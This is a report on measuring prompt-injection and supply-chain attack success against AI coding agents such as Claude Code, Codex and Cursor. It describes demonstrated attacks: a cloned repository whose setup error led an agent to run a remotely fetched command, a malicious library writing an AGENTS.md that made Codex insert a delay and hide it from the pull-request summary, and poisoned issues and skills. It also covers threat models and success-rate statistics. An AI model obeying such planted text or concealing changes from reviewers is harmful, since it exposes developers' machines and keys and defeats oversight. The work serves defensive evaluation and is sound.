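# Measuring how often AI coding agents fall to prompt injection and supply-chain attacks

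## How coding agents work and how they are attacked

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, edit code, run commands and use the network to finish a programming task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent works through it, often for dozens of steps without further help. Much of the material it handles, such as documentation, bug reports, web pages and packages of ready-made code, comes from people the developer has never met. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can try to steer the agent. If the attempt works, the attacker's commands run with the developer's permissions, which usually cover passwords, access keys and private source code.

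These attacks take two main forms. In prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in text that the model reads. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component that the victim installs or trusts. Supply-chain attacks are much older than coding agents, while prompt injection began with language models.

Researchers also ask how secure an agent's code is when nobody is attacking the agent, and whether an agent will help a user write malware. Both questions fall outside the subject of this report, which is harm that a third party causes when the user is honest, even if the agent is competent.

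### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. It first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the developer's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

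The model itself only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. The text that goes back to the model matters more for security. In one of Bolin's examples, the agent prints a project's README, the file that introduces the project, and its contents are added to the same running list as the developer's request. Claude Code works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) holds the conversation, file contents, command output and system instructions together. Anthropic says the agent can run "any command you could run".

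### Where outsiders enter an ordinary task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get an unfamiliar open-source project running. The work has four steps, and each brings in outside material.

1. The agent clones the repository, that is, copies the project's files to the machine. Every file is now the work of whoever could write to that repository. Some files have a special standing, because the harness loads them without waiting for the model to open them: project instruction files, rule files, settings. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, list disclosed flaws in several products where a poisoned settings file led to code execution before the developer saw a warning.
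2. The agent reads the README. Outside text enters here by design, since the agent opens the file to find out what to do next. If the task involves a bug report, the barrier for the attacker drops further, because on a public project almost anyone with an account can file one.
3. The agent installs the project's dependencies, the packages it needs in order to work. Outside code enters, usually from many authors at once.
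4. The agent runs the tests. The test files are programs that strangers wrote, and they now execute. Their output, including any error messages, goes back into the prompt as text, so code that came from outside can also supply the next thing the model reads.

To do its job, a coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds in files, such as those in a README, so it cannot ignore them all. The difficulty is telling which instructions serve the developer's purpose and which serve somebody else's.

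### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

Engineers have met this problem before. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the older telephone network carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could command the switch by whistling the right tone. A redesign moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction.

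Language models have no equivalent. They receive one stream of tokens (the word fragments they process) and predict what comes next. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore rejects the comparison with SQL in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. It describes a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between" instructions and data, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

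Developers have a partial substitute in role labels. The harness or the model's provider marks each piece of the prompt as coming from the system, the user, a tool and so on, and the provider trains the model to give some roles more weight than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) developed a way to test whether the labels affect the model's internal processing as intended. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from differences caused by the labels.

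They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With correct labels, the classifier gave the passages of model reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83 per cent with all labels removed and 85 per cent with the entire conversation labelled as user text, so the labels had little effect compared with the wording. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak files, the success rate rose with the amount of role confusion the classifier found, from 2 per cent at the lowest level to 70 per cent at the highest.

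In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain commands planted in a web page succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26 per cent. When the researchers added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56 and 70 per cent on all the models. Their explanation is that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not where text comes from. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist more. But if the explanation is right, a good score against well-known attacks shows little about how a model will handle unfamiliar ones, and this is the main reason the rate of compromise is hard to measure.

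### Direct and indirect injection

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) distinguishes attacks by how the attacker's instruction reaches the agent. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the instruction through the main input channel, as when a user tries to persuade a chatbot to break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker embeds the instruction in outside content that the agent reads during its task. Direct injection matters little for a coding agent on a developer's machine, because the person at the keyboard already has the access an attacker would want, but indirect injection lets an outsider give the agent instructions.

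The carrier is the place where the planted instruction sits. Maloyan and Namiot count READMEs, code comments, bug reports and the files that list a project's packages among the possible carriers. Liu and colleagues add file names, outside services connected to the agent, and the rule files and skills (reusable sets of instructions and files) that developers download to improve their agents. They also point out that the planted text need not look like an attack. A calm sentence worded like a project convention can be enough, because the agent has good reason to follow those conventions.

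The harm from an injection depends on what actions the model can take. In a chatbot, as Liu and colleagues note, the harm is limited to text, which the user can read and reject. An agent may already have run the injected command by the time the user reads its answer.

### Packages, registries and supply-chain attacks

Nearly all modern programs include code written by other people. A package registry is a public store of reusable components, called packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Almost anyone can publish a package, and usually nobody reviews it before it appears. A project lists the packages it needs in a manifest file, often with a lock file that fixes exact versions. Each of those packages may need others, so a short manifest can bring in hundreds of packages whose names the developer has never seen.

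Installing a package can also run code from it. Several package formats allow scripts that run during installation, with the permissions of whoever started it. Some package managers now block these scripts unless the user allows them, but the package's ordinary code still runs when the project loads it, for instance when the tests start.

An attacker can exploit this arrangement by taking over a package maintainer's account and releasing a malicious update. An attacker can also typosquat, which means registering a package under a name easily mistaken for that of a known one. Language models have made a variant of this possible, in which an attacker registers a plausible package name that a model has hallucinated and waits for the package to be installed.

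Supply-chain attacks and prompt injection can each happen without the other, but an attacker can combine them by planting text that leads an agent to install a malicious package. The text only recommends the package, and the package contains harmful code but no instructions to a model. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions may therefore pass the text, and a developer watching the agent would see what looks like a routine installation.

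### Model, harness, permission mode and sandbox

Whether a planted instruction becomes an action depends on the model, the harness, the permission mode and the sandbox. The harness determines what text reaches the model and which tools the model can call. The permission mode determines which actions need approval. The sandbox isolates running commands and limits what they can reach. An attack may therefore fail even if the model follows the planted instruction.

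In Claude Code, the permission mode makes a large difference to the risk of attack. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode, which stops for the user's approval before most edits, shell commands and network access, and an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. The reviewing model does not receive the results of tool calls, so hostile text in a file cannot influence it directly. By default, it blocks commands that download and execute code, but it allows the agent to install packages listed in the project's manifest or lock file. This is sensible for a developer's own project but riskier for a freshly cloned one, where a stranger wrote the manifest. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

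OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. A sandbox mode limits what commands can do, and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission. On a developer's machine, the default sandbox blocks commands from accessing the network and lets them write only to the project's workspace. In the cloud version, packages are installed online during a setup phase, and the agent then works offline unless the user chooses otherwise. However, according to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from connected outside servers must provide their own protection.

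| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network access | The "untrusted" approval policy runs only known-safe read operations without asking |
| Automatic approval | In auto mode a second model reviews actions | The Auto preset runs commands freely inside the workspace sandbox and asks before they leave it; a reviewer agent can answer instead of the user |
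| No checks | Bypass mode runs nearly everything without asking | The full-access option removes both sandbox and approvals |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Codex's Auto preset relies on a sandbox, whereas Claude Code's auto mode relies on a model's judgement and works with or without one. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends using the bypass mode only in isolated containers and virtual machines.

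### The 0DIN demonstration

On 25 June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, published a case that combines most of these elements. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) prepared a public repository with ordinary-looking setup notes and asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent installed what the notes listed and met an error. The error message gave a setup command as the fix, and the agent ran it. That command started a script, which fetched and executed another command from an internet record the researchers controlled. This gave the researchers an interactive session on the machine with the developer's own rights.

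A script in the repository fetched the harmful payload from outside at run time and executed it, so an attacker could replace the payload at any moment without changing any file in the project. A careful reviewer could object to that script alone, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in concluding that no scanner would ever catch the attack. They are right, however, that the agent evaluated a routine setup command and never saw what the command would eventually execute.

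This attack could be classified as prompt injection or as running untrusted code. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes hidden "indirect prompts" but also reports that the repository held "no malicious instructions or code". The attack fits the prompt injection label because an attacker's text steered the agent. But a developer who followed the same notes by hand would have had their machine compromised in the same way, which makes it also a case of running untrusted code. Anyone who counts successful attacks has to decide beforehand how to classify such cases.

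Hall and Engelbrecht do not report how often the attack worked, which version of Claude Code they used, or which permission mode it ran in. They show that the attack is possible, but not that it is likely. A sandbox without network access would presumably have stopped the script from fetching its command. They propose that agents show what a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also reports this proposal.

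## Stating the threat model before testing

Hall and Engelbrecht's attack worked at least once, on some version of Claude Code, with some set of permissions. To measure how often such an attack works, a tester first has to fix the conditions in a threat model, which states what the attacker controls, knows and wants, how many attempts the attacker gets, and what the user does in the meantime. Readers need the threat model to interpret the success rate, because the same agent can look safe or helpless depending on the conditions.

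Researchers at NVIDIA saw this with Cursor. Its built-in protections blocked an instruction planted in a GitHub issue. But when the attack came through a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), Cursor installed a harmful Python package, and the code hidden in it ran during installation. The number of tries can matter just as much. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks over several rounds, adapting its approach to the target's responses. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0 to 1 per cent. That figure covers only an attacker that stops after one try, so reporting it alone would make the targets look almost immune.

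Researchers studying adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a classifier err, had already faced this problem. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a strong defence withstands both existing and future attacks "within the specified threat model". Someone who claims a defence is secure without stating a threat model can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope.

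### What the attacker controls

Who can mount the attack depends on the carrier. Almost anyone can post an issue on a public project. To plant a code comment or a rules file, an attacker needs an accepted contribution, a maintainer's account or a repository of their own. An attacker using a web page needs one that the agent is likely to open. Packages and skills are easy to publish, but they do nothing until a user or an agent chooses them.

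Maloyan and Namiot sort attackers into three levels. A content injector can write issues, pull requests, comments, documentation and web pages. A tool publisher can also release skills, extensions and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A network attacker can also intercept or redirect traffic. At every level, the attacker cannot change the agent's system prompt or the user's messages. Oddly, the levels leave out attackers who publish ordinary software packages.

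Some threat models combine attackers who need separate tests. In *SkillShield* (2026), the adversary may plant instructions in issues, dependencies and documentation, but may also be a malicious user who submits the task itself. The benchmark it uses does not separate the two sources, so the paper makes no separate claim about instructions planted in project files.

The attacker's access also has to be realistic. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises earlier work for overstating what a real attacker can do by letting the attacker modify the agent's surroundings at will. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), the attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or a contributor to a repository, who can write only where that role normally writes, and the agent must have an ordinary reason to read what is there. The security company Gray Swan applied a looser rule in its tests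 for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), requiring that arbitrary outsiders be able to reach each injection point "in a reasonable way".

### What the attacker knows

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates an attacker's access to the model from their knowledge of the task. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute which changes to a text will most influence the model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. Either kind of attacker may know the exact task and the state of the environment, including file names, or may have to write one instruction that works whatever the user asks for.

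The same paper assumes that the attacker knows the tools and prompt templates. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. For coding agents, the assumption is close to the truth. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which studies a different attack where the attacker trains a backdoor into a model, notes that anyone who runs a harness can observe its system prompt and tool descriptions. Some tests assume the attacker knows less. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), the attacker has to write a rules file that works without knowing anything about the victim's model, system prompt or harness.

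The task is harder for an outsider to discover, though often easy to guess. *Beyond Instruction Override* assumes an attacker who does not know the user's request but can foresee which decisions the planted source will inform. Because this attacker cannot make the agent reach one of those decisions, the benchmark pairs every attack with a task in which the agent does. The resulting success rate applies only to runs that reach such a decision, and does not measure how common those runs are.

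### How many attempts, and whether failures are visible

A threat model should state both how many attempts reach the victim and how much the attacker can practise beforehand. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the attacker knows which agent is under test and uses each observed response to improve later attempts. An attacker who plants text in a stranger's project may never learn what happened to it, but can still install the same agent, practise on a private copy for as long as the budget allows, and then deliver the best version once.

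Visibility also affects the defender. An attacker can keep posting new versions of a suspicious issue if the agent silently ignores the text, but may not get a second try if the agent warns its owner.

### What counts as the goal, and what the user does

Maloyan and Namiot list five goals: stealing data, inserting malicious code, gaining higher privileges, disrupting work, and establishing lasting access. These goals need different things from the agent. To steal a key, an attacker needs the agent to read it and a way to send it out. Deleting a project takes only write access. A backdoor has to survive until somebody merges the code, which may be days after the agent has finished. A test of one goal therefore gives little information about the others. In the Beam tests, Gray Swan chose only objectives the agent could accomplish in a single turn, so the results do not cover attacks that need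 several turns.

The goal also has to be narrow enough to check. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) studies skills designed to make an agent invent package names. It separately measures whether the model names at least one package that doesn't exist and whether it writes a command to install one. The second outcome is much closer to harm, but it causes harm only if an attacker has registered the name and the command runs.

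A developer may approve each action, watch the agent work, or be absent. Approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because, as Maloyan and Namiot point out, too many confirmation requests wear people down. Their product comparison also depends heavily on the assumed level of oversight. They rate Claude Code's vulnerability as low partly because of "mandatory tool confirmation", but auto mode is now the default in the terminal, so the rating applies to users who have chosen a stricter setting.

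### The 78-study review and its 85 per cent

Maloyan and Namiot's review draws on 78 studies and classifies attacks by delivery vector, modality and propagation. The delivery vector is how the instruction arrives, which may be directly, indirectly or through a protocol such as MCP. The modality is the form of the attack, such as plain text, code whose meaning misleads the model, or an image, audio or video. Propagation is whether the attack ends with a single interaction, persists in settings or memory, or spreads to other projects and agents. One attack can fall under several headings. For example, a poisoned rules file that changes the agent's configuration is both indirect and persistent.

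The scheme is useful for finding gaps in a test suite, such as a lack of persistent attacks. It cannot replace a threat model, because none of its dimensions covers what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets or whether the user is present.

The review's best-known number needs to be read with more care. Its abstract states that success rates against state-of-the-art defences exceed 85 per cent when attackers adapt. Maloyan and Namiot ran no replication experiments and took their rates from other work, chiefly three sources. One of these, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 defences with attacks tuned to each and exceeded 90 per cent success against most of them. The six rates in the review's table of adaptive results, which it credits to this paper, range from 78 to 93 per cent, and three of them do not exceed 85.

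The table also differs from its source. Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates of more than 90 per cent against Google's Model Armor filter and 71 per cent against another filter, PIGuard, but the review gives 78 and 89 per cent. Nasr and colleagues did not test coding agents, and the 12 defences they did test do not include two of the six in the table, TaskTracker and one labelled "Instruction Det."

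In its conclusion, the review uses the 85 per cent figure for a different quantity, the share of identified attacks that compromise at least one major platform. It reports the same finding when it describes *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which ran 17 types of attack against three platforms, 15 times each. That share is different from a success rate. If every attack type always worked on one platform and never on the other two, the share would be 100 per cent, but the average success rate would be 33 per cent. Results can differ this sharply between platforms, as in *MCPSecBench*, where the prompt injection attack never succeeded on Claude Desktop and always succeeded on Cursor.

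So the 85 per cent figure does not measure how often adaptive attackers compromise coding agents. But Nasr and colleagues provide solid support for the broader claim that defences that score well against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt.

### How much harm the agent adds

Some attackers can do a lot of damage even if no agent is involved. A fair measure of the agent's risk subtracts how often the same attacker, with the same initial access, would succeed without it. Suppose 30% of developers would run a hostile repository's setup script by hand, and an agent runs it 40% of the time. The agent has added only 10 percentage points to the attack's success rate.

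NVIDIA and OpenAI disagreed over this baseline. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team (staff who attack systems in order to test them). The team built a small program that used a malicious library they had made, then asked Codex, working in an isolated container without internet access, to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file, the project instruction file that Codex treats as trusted. Codex followed the new instructions, inserting a five-minute delay into the program and adding a comment that kept the delay out of the pull request summary.

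NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the change in the diff, the line-by-line record of edits. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA published the case on 20 April 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026). NVIDIA called OpenAI's conclusion "a fair assessment" but maintained that agents give supply-chain risk a new dimension.

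OpenAI has the better argument about the harm that NVIDIA demonstrated. The program already called the malicious library, so the attacker could have put the delay in the library without using an agent. NVIDIA also suggests that the attack might lead to code execution in the automated checks that run on pull requests, but any check that builds and runs the program would execute the library anyway.

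NVIDIA's argument is stronger about what happens later. The library ran in a container with no internet access, so it could reach little. The pull request carried the attacker's change out of the container and into the project's code, where it would remain even if the developers later removed the library. The library could have edited the source files itself, but an attacker writing a fixed script has to anticipate the code it will edit, whereas an agent can adapt a general instruction to whatever code it finds. The misleading summary may also help the change get past a hurried reviewer.

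To test whether these advantages matter much, a tester could give reviewers pull requests from two versions of the attack and count how many harmful changes they merge from each. In one version the library would edit the code directly, and in the other it would redirect the agent. NVIDIA reports one demonstration without this comparison, so OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable but untested.

It also does not carry over to every poisoned AGENTS.md file. Backslash Security describes an injection through an AGENTS.md file against Codex's command-line version and warns against unattended runs on repositories that the user did not write. In that case, the file can arrive with the repository, before the attacker has any code running on the victim's machine. The attacker then gains through the agent the access that NVIDIA's attacker already had.

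Sometimes the two sides disagree about the baseline. PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files* reports that a project's configuration can run code as soon as the user accepts Codex's opening dialog. The reply to its disclosure was that the user was "already accepting the risk". That is persuasive for a developer who meant to run the project. PromptArmor objects that the dialog warns about prompt injection, but its real function is to let the configuration load, so someone who only wanted to read the code may accept a risk they did not intend to take.

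### Worst case or expected loss

Permissive threat models give the attacker more than most real attackers have. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), the program that writes the attacks receives the user's request, the relevant context and an accepted example of the correct outcome. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, describes its own assumptions as "more permissive than typical real-world conditions".

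Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power so that the result reflects the strength of the defence, not the attacker's limitations. This is the right way to find the worst case, which matters to a company guarding something a determined attacker would spend months trying to reach.

A team deciding whether to let an agent handle its bug reports may care more about expected loss:

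expected loss = number of tasks × chance that a task meets planted material × chance that the attack then succeeds × average cost of a success

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 issues a year, one in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, and 5 per cent of those instructions succeed. The team using the agent should expect an average of one compromise every two years. Most benchmarks estimate only the success rate, which is 5 per cent in this example. Estimating how often the agent will encounter planted instructions requires observing real attacks. That frequency will not stay constant, because more people will plant instructions if it becomes worthwhile.

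A low attack success rate under a permissive threat model suggests that the rate would also be low under a realistic one, provided the attacks were competent. A high rate under a realistic model is a clear warning. The other combinations are harder to interpret. A high rate under permissive assumptions shows that a weakness exists but not how often a stranger could exploit it, and a low rate under realistic assumptions may only mean that the test attacker lacked information or practice.

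### Three threat models filled in

| | Stranger's issue, unattended agent | Cloned repository on a laptop | Misnamed package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | The text of an issue on a public project | Every file in the repository | A package and its name on a public registry |
| Attacker knows | The project, perhaps the harness, and roughly the task | The likely request, but not its wording or the harness | Nothing about the particular victim |
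| Attempts and feedback | Several issues; the agent's replies may be public | Usually one per developer, but many developers; little feedback | One package can reach many victims; failures are invisible |
| Goal | Steal the job's access keys or run commands | Run commands with the developer's rights | Run code at installation or stay in the project |
| User | Absent | Accepts the opening dialog, watches some of the work | May approve an installation that looks routine |
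| Harm possible without the agent | Almost none | Considerable, if the developer would have run the project anyway | Some, since people also mistype names |

When a stranger posts a malicious issue, the agent adds nearly all the harm, because posting text on a website does not normally let anyone run commands. The attacker also has a good idea of the agent's task, since the issue supplies it. In Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a researcher asked the cloud version of Codex to investigate a poisoned issue, and the attacker's server gained remote control of the agent's environment. The attack needed internet access, and the list of permitted sites was broad enough to include a server the attacker had rented. Anyone testing this scenario therefore has to report the network settings along with the success rate.

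Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) suggests realistic pretexts for the cloned repository, such as a take-home exercise for a job interview or a sample application from a new vendor. It also describes code that runs after the developer trusts the project but before the first prompt. The model plays no part in that attack, so a benchmark that starts with a user's request would miss it. Other attacks do go through the model. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, used prompt injections in third-party code to make Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's commands. The baseline is hardest to set for the cloned repository, because it depends on whether the developer wanted to run the project or only read it.

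The misnamed-package attack requires no planted instruction, only an agent that mistypes or invents the name. In a stronger version, the attacker also publishes a rules file or a skill that steers agents towards the name, as in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* and *Harmless Yet Harmful*. The two versions should have separate rates, because the stronger one works only on people who have adopted the attacker's file. The comparison with human developers should also include the number of packages installed. HiddenLayer's *How Coding Agents Are Changing Application Risk* (2026) argues that agents add packages at a speed and scale that leave fewer opportunities for review. An agent that picks a wrong name less often than a person does could still install more malicious packages in a year.

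## Defining a successful attack and calculating the rate

A tester has to decide at what point an attack counts as successful. An agent may read a planted instruction and ignore it, start to follow it but be blocked by the sandbox, or carry it out in full without causing damage. Two teams can publish very different rates from the same runs because they count success at different points.

### The stages of an attack

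A prompt injection against a coding agent can pass through five stages:

1. **Exposure:** the agent reads the planted text.
2. **Attempt:** the agent tries the harmful action, for example by requesting a command.
3. **Completion:** the action runs to the end. A sandbox, an approval prompt or a missing file can prevent this.
4. **Harm:** the attacker gains something, such as a stolen key that still works.
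5. **Disclosure:** the agent tells the user what happened, or doesn't. A warning can also come earlier, before any harm.

The chance of harm is a product of the chances at each step:

P(harm) = P(reads) × P(tries, having read) × P(completes, having tried) × P(harm, having completed)

Suppose an agent reads the planted text in 80 per cent of runs and attempts the injected action in 10 per cent of those. It completes half of its attempts, and half of the completed actions do damage. A tester could correctly report a success rate of 10 per cent (attempts among runs where the agent read the text), 8 per cent (attempts among all runs), 4 per cent (completed actions among all runs) or 2 per cent (damaging actions among all runs).

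An agent that never uses a poisoned file can appear to have resisted the attack. In *SkillHarm*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents poisoned skills and calculated two attack success rates, one over all runs and one over only the runs in which the agent used the poisoned file. For Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, in attacks that unfold over two sessions, the rates were 9.4 and 41.5 per cent. Dividing the first by the second suggests that the agent used the file in fewer than a quarter of the runs. The lower rate describes what happened on these tasks, while the higher one is a better guide to tasks that need the file. Even the higher rate doesn't isolate the model's resistance, because the runs in which the agent used the file may differ in other ways from the rest.

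A tester can also guarantee that the agent is exposed to the attack. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of an agent called OpenClaw, separates the agent's accepting a planted change to its stored files from its later acting on that change. To measure the second step, the study places the poisoned content in the workspace before the session starts, so that every run reaches it.

The choice of stage had a large effect in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested an open-source agent framework in 14,560 runs on material containing planted instructions. A program applying fixed rules to the run records classified 5.6 per cent of runs as full successes and another 2.0 per cent as partial successes. A language model classified 5.3 per cent of the same runs as full successes and another 7.3 per cent as partial. The overall rate therefore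 ranges from 5.3 to 12.6 per cent, depending on the judge and on whether partial successes count.

The choice of goal made an even larger difference. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to output a certain string, while the rest required an action such as running a command or sending an email. According to the model judge, attacks fully succeeded in 35.7 per cent of runs with a string goal and 2.5 per cent of runs with an action goal. String goals made up less than a tenth of the runs but accounted for more than half of the full successes. No run caused harm, because the tools for sending email and running commands were dummies that only logged the request.

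Instructions to judges also vary. *Divide and Inject* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent performs the attacker's action on the right target; reading the malicious content does not count. A scoring guide in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* accepts any step towards the attacker's goal. That guide appears to be meant for finding better attacks, where rewarding progress makes sense, but it would inflate a published success rate. *AgentArmor* (2025) has one label for attacks that the agent only partly carries out and another for those it carries out with the wrong parameters. In the second case, an agent might obey an instruction to send the attacker a key but use a mistyped address, so the attacker never receives it.

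Code that an agent writes for an attacker also has to work. *Breaking the Code* (2025) studied attacks by malicious users rather than planted instructions, but its measures apply here too. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 with a single text prompt and an empty workspace succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, but the model produced malicious code that ran without errors 41.5 per cent of the time.

### Three rates

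Once the tester has defined success for a single attempt, there are three common ways to combine the attempts:

- **attempt-level attack success rate** = successful attempts ÷ all attempts
- **scenario-level attack success rate** = scenarios with at least one successful attempt ÷ all scenarios
- **success within k attempts** = the probability that an attacker who may try k times succeeds at least once

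Published work often calls all of these "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how this can mislead, using an earlier comparison of two jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse). One method scored 89 per cent and the other 31 per cent, but the first was scored on the most promising of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. A request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

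The share of scenarios that attackers break means little without the number of attempts they had at each one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that, with extended thinking (the model reasons at length before acting) and without added safeguards, attackers broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios (33 per cent) and 11 of 129 browser scenarios (9 per cent). But the coding attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and the browser attacker had 10. Per attempt, the browser attacks succeeded more often, at 3.70 per cent compared with 0.56 per cent for coding. The attacks also differed, so neither comparison settles which use of the model is safer.

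The attempt-level rate has its own weakness, because it depends on when the attacker stops. If the coding attacker had stopped at its first success in each scenario, it would have recorded 13 successes, and the 27 unbroken scenarios would still have used all 5,400 of their attempts. With the same agent and attacks, the attempt-level rate would then have been at most 0.24 per cent, less than half the published figure, while the scenario-level rate would not have changed.

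### When 1 − (1 − p)^k holds

Many people calculate success within k attempts from the attempt-level rate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of an attack that works 1 per cent of the time. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60 per cent chance of working at least once. They add that the formula behind this figure may not hold when attackers adapt or when requests differ in difficulty.

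Anthropic's coding test shows how far off it can be. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool tuned on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. It made 200 attempts on each scenario, or 8,000 altogether, and 0.56 per cent of them succeeded, which is about 45 successes. If every attempt had been independent with the same 0.56 per cent chance, the probability of breaking a given scenario would have been

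1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 ≈ 0.67

and Shade should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios. It actually broke 13. The 45 successes must have been bunched, with an average of between three and four in each broken scenario and none in the other 27.

The same pattern appears in other rows of the system card. All the tests below gave the attacker 200 attempts per scenario, with thinking on and no added safeguards. The last column is calculated from the attempt-level rate.

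| Model and test | Attempt-level rate | Scenarios broken | Prediction if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

In the computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5 per cent of attempts in that scenario succeeded, so the overall average of 0.54 per cent does not match the rate in any single scenario.

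Bunching can arise because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. For example, an attacker might make 10 attempts at each of two scenarios, with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt in the first and no chance in the second. The attacker has a 65 per cent chance of breaking the first and will never break the second, for an average of 33 per cent. Putting the average chance per attempt of 5 per cent into the formula gives 40 per cent. The formula always overestimates when the chance per attempt differs between scenarios, because a higher chance adds little in scenarios that the attacker would probably break anyway. In the coding test, 13 scenarios with a 1.7 per cent chance per attempt and 27 with no chance would produce almost exactly the observed result.

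Attempts within a scenario may also depend on each other. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it, which produces a run of successes in that scenario. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts and could break more scenarios than the formula predicts. How much each of these effects contributed can't be determined from Anthropic's totals, because that would require each scenario's results in the order the attempts were made.

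The error can be small for a few attempts but large for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for 10 and 63 per cent for 100. From the single-attempt rate, the formula gives 38 per cent for 10 attempts and 99 per cent for 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts, for which the formula gives almost 100 per cent.

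### Estimating the rate for other numbers of attempts

A tester who keeps the results for each scenario does not need the formula. If a scenario had n attempts and c successes, the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

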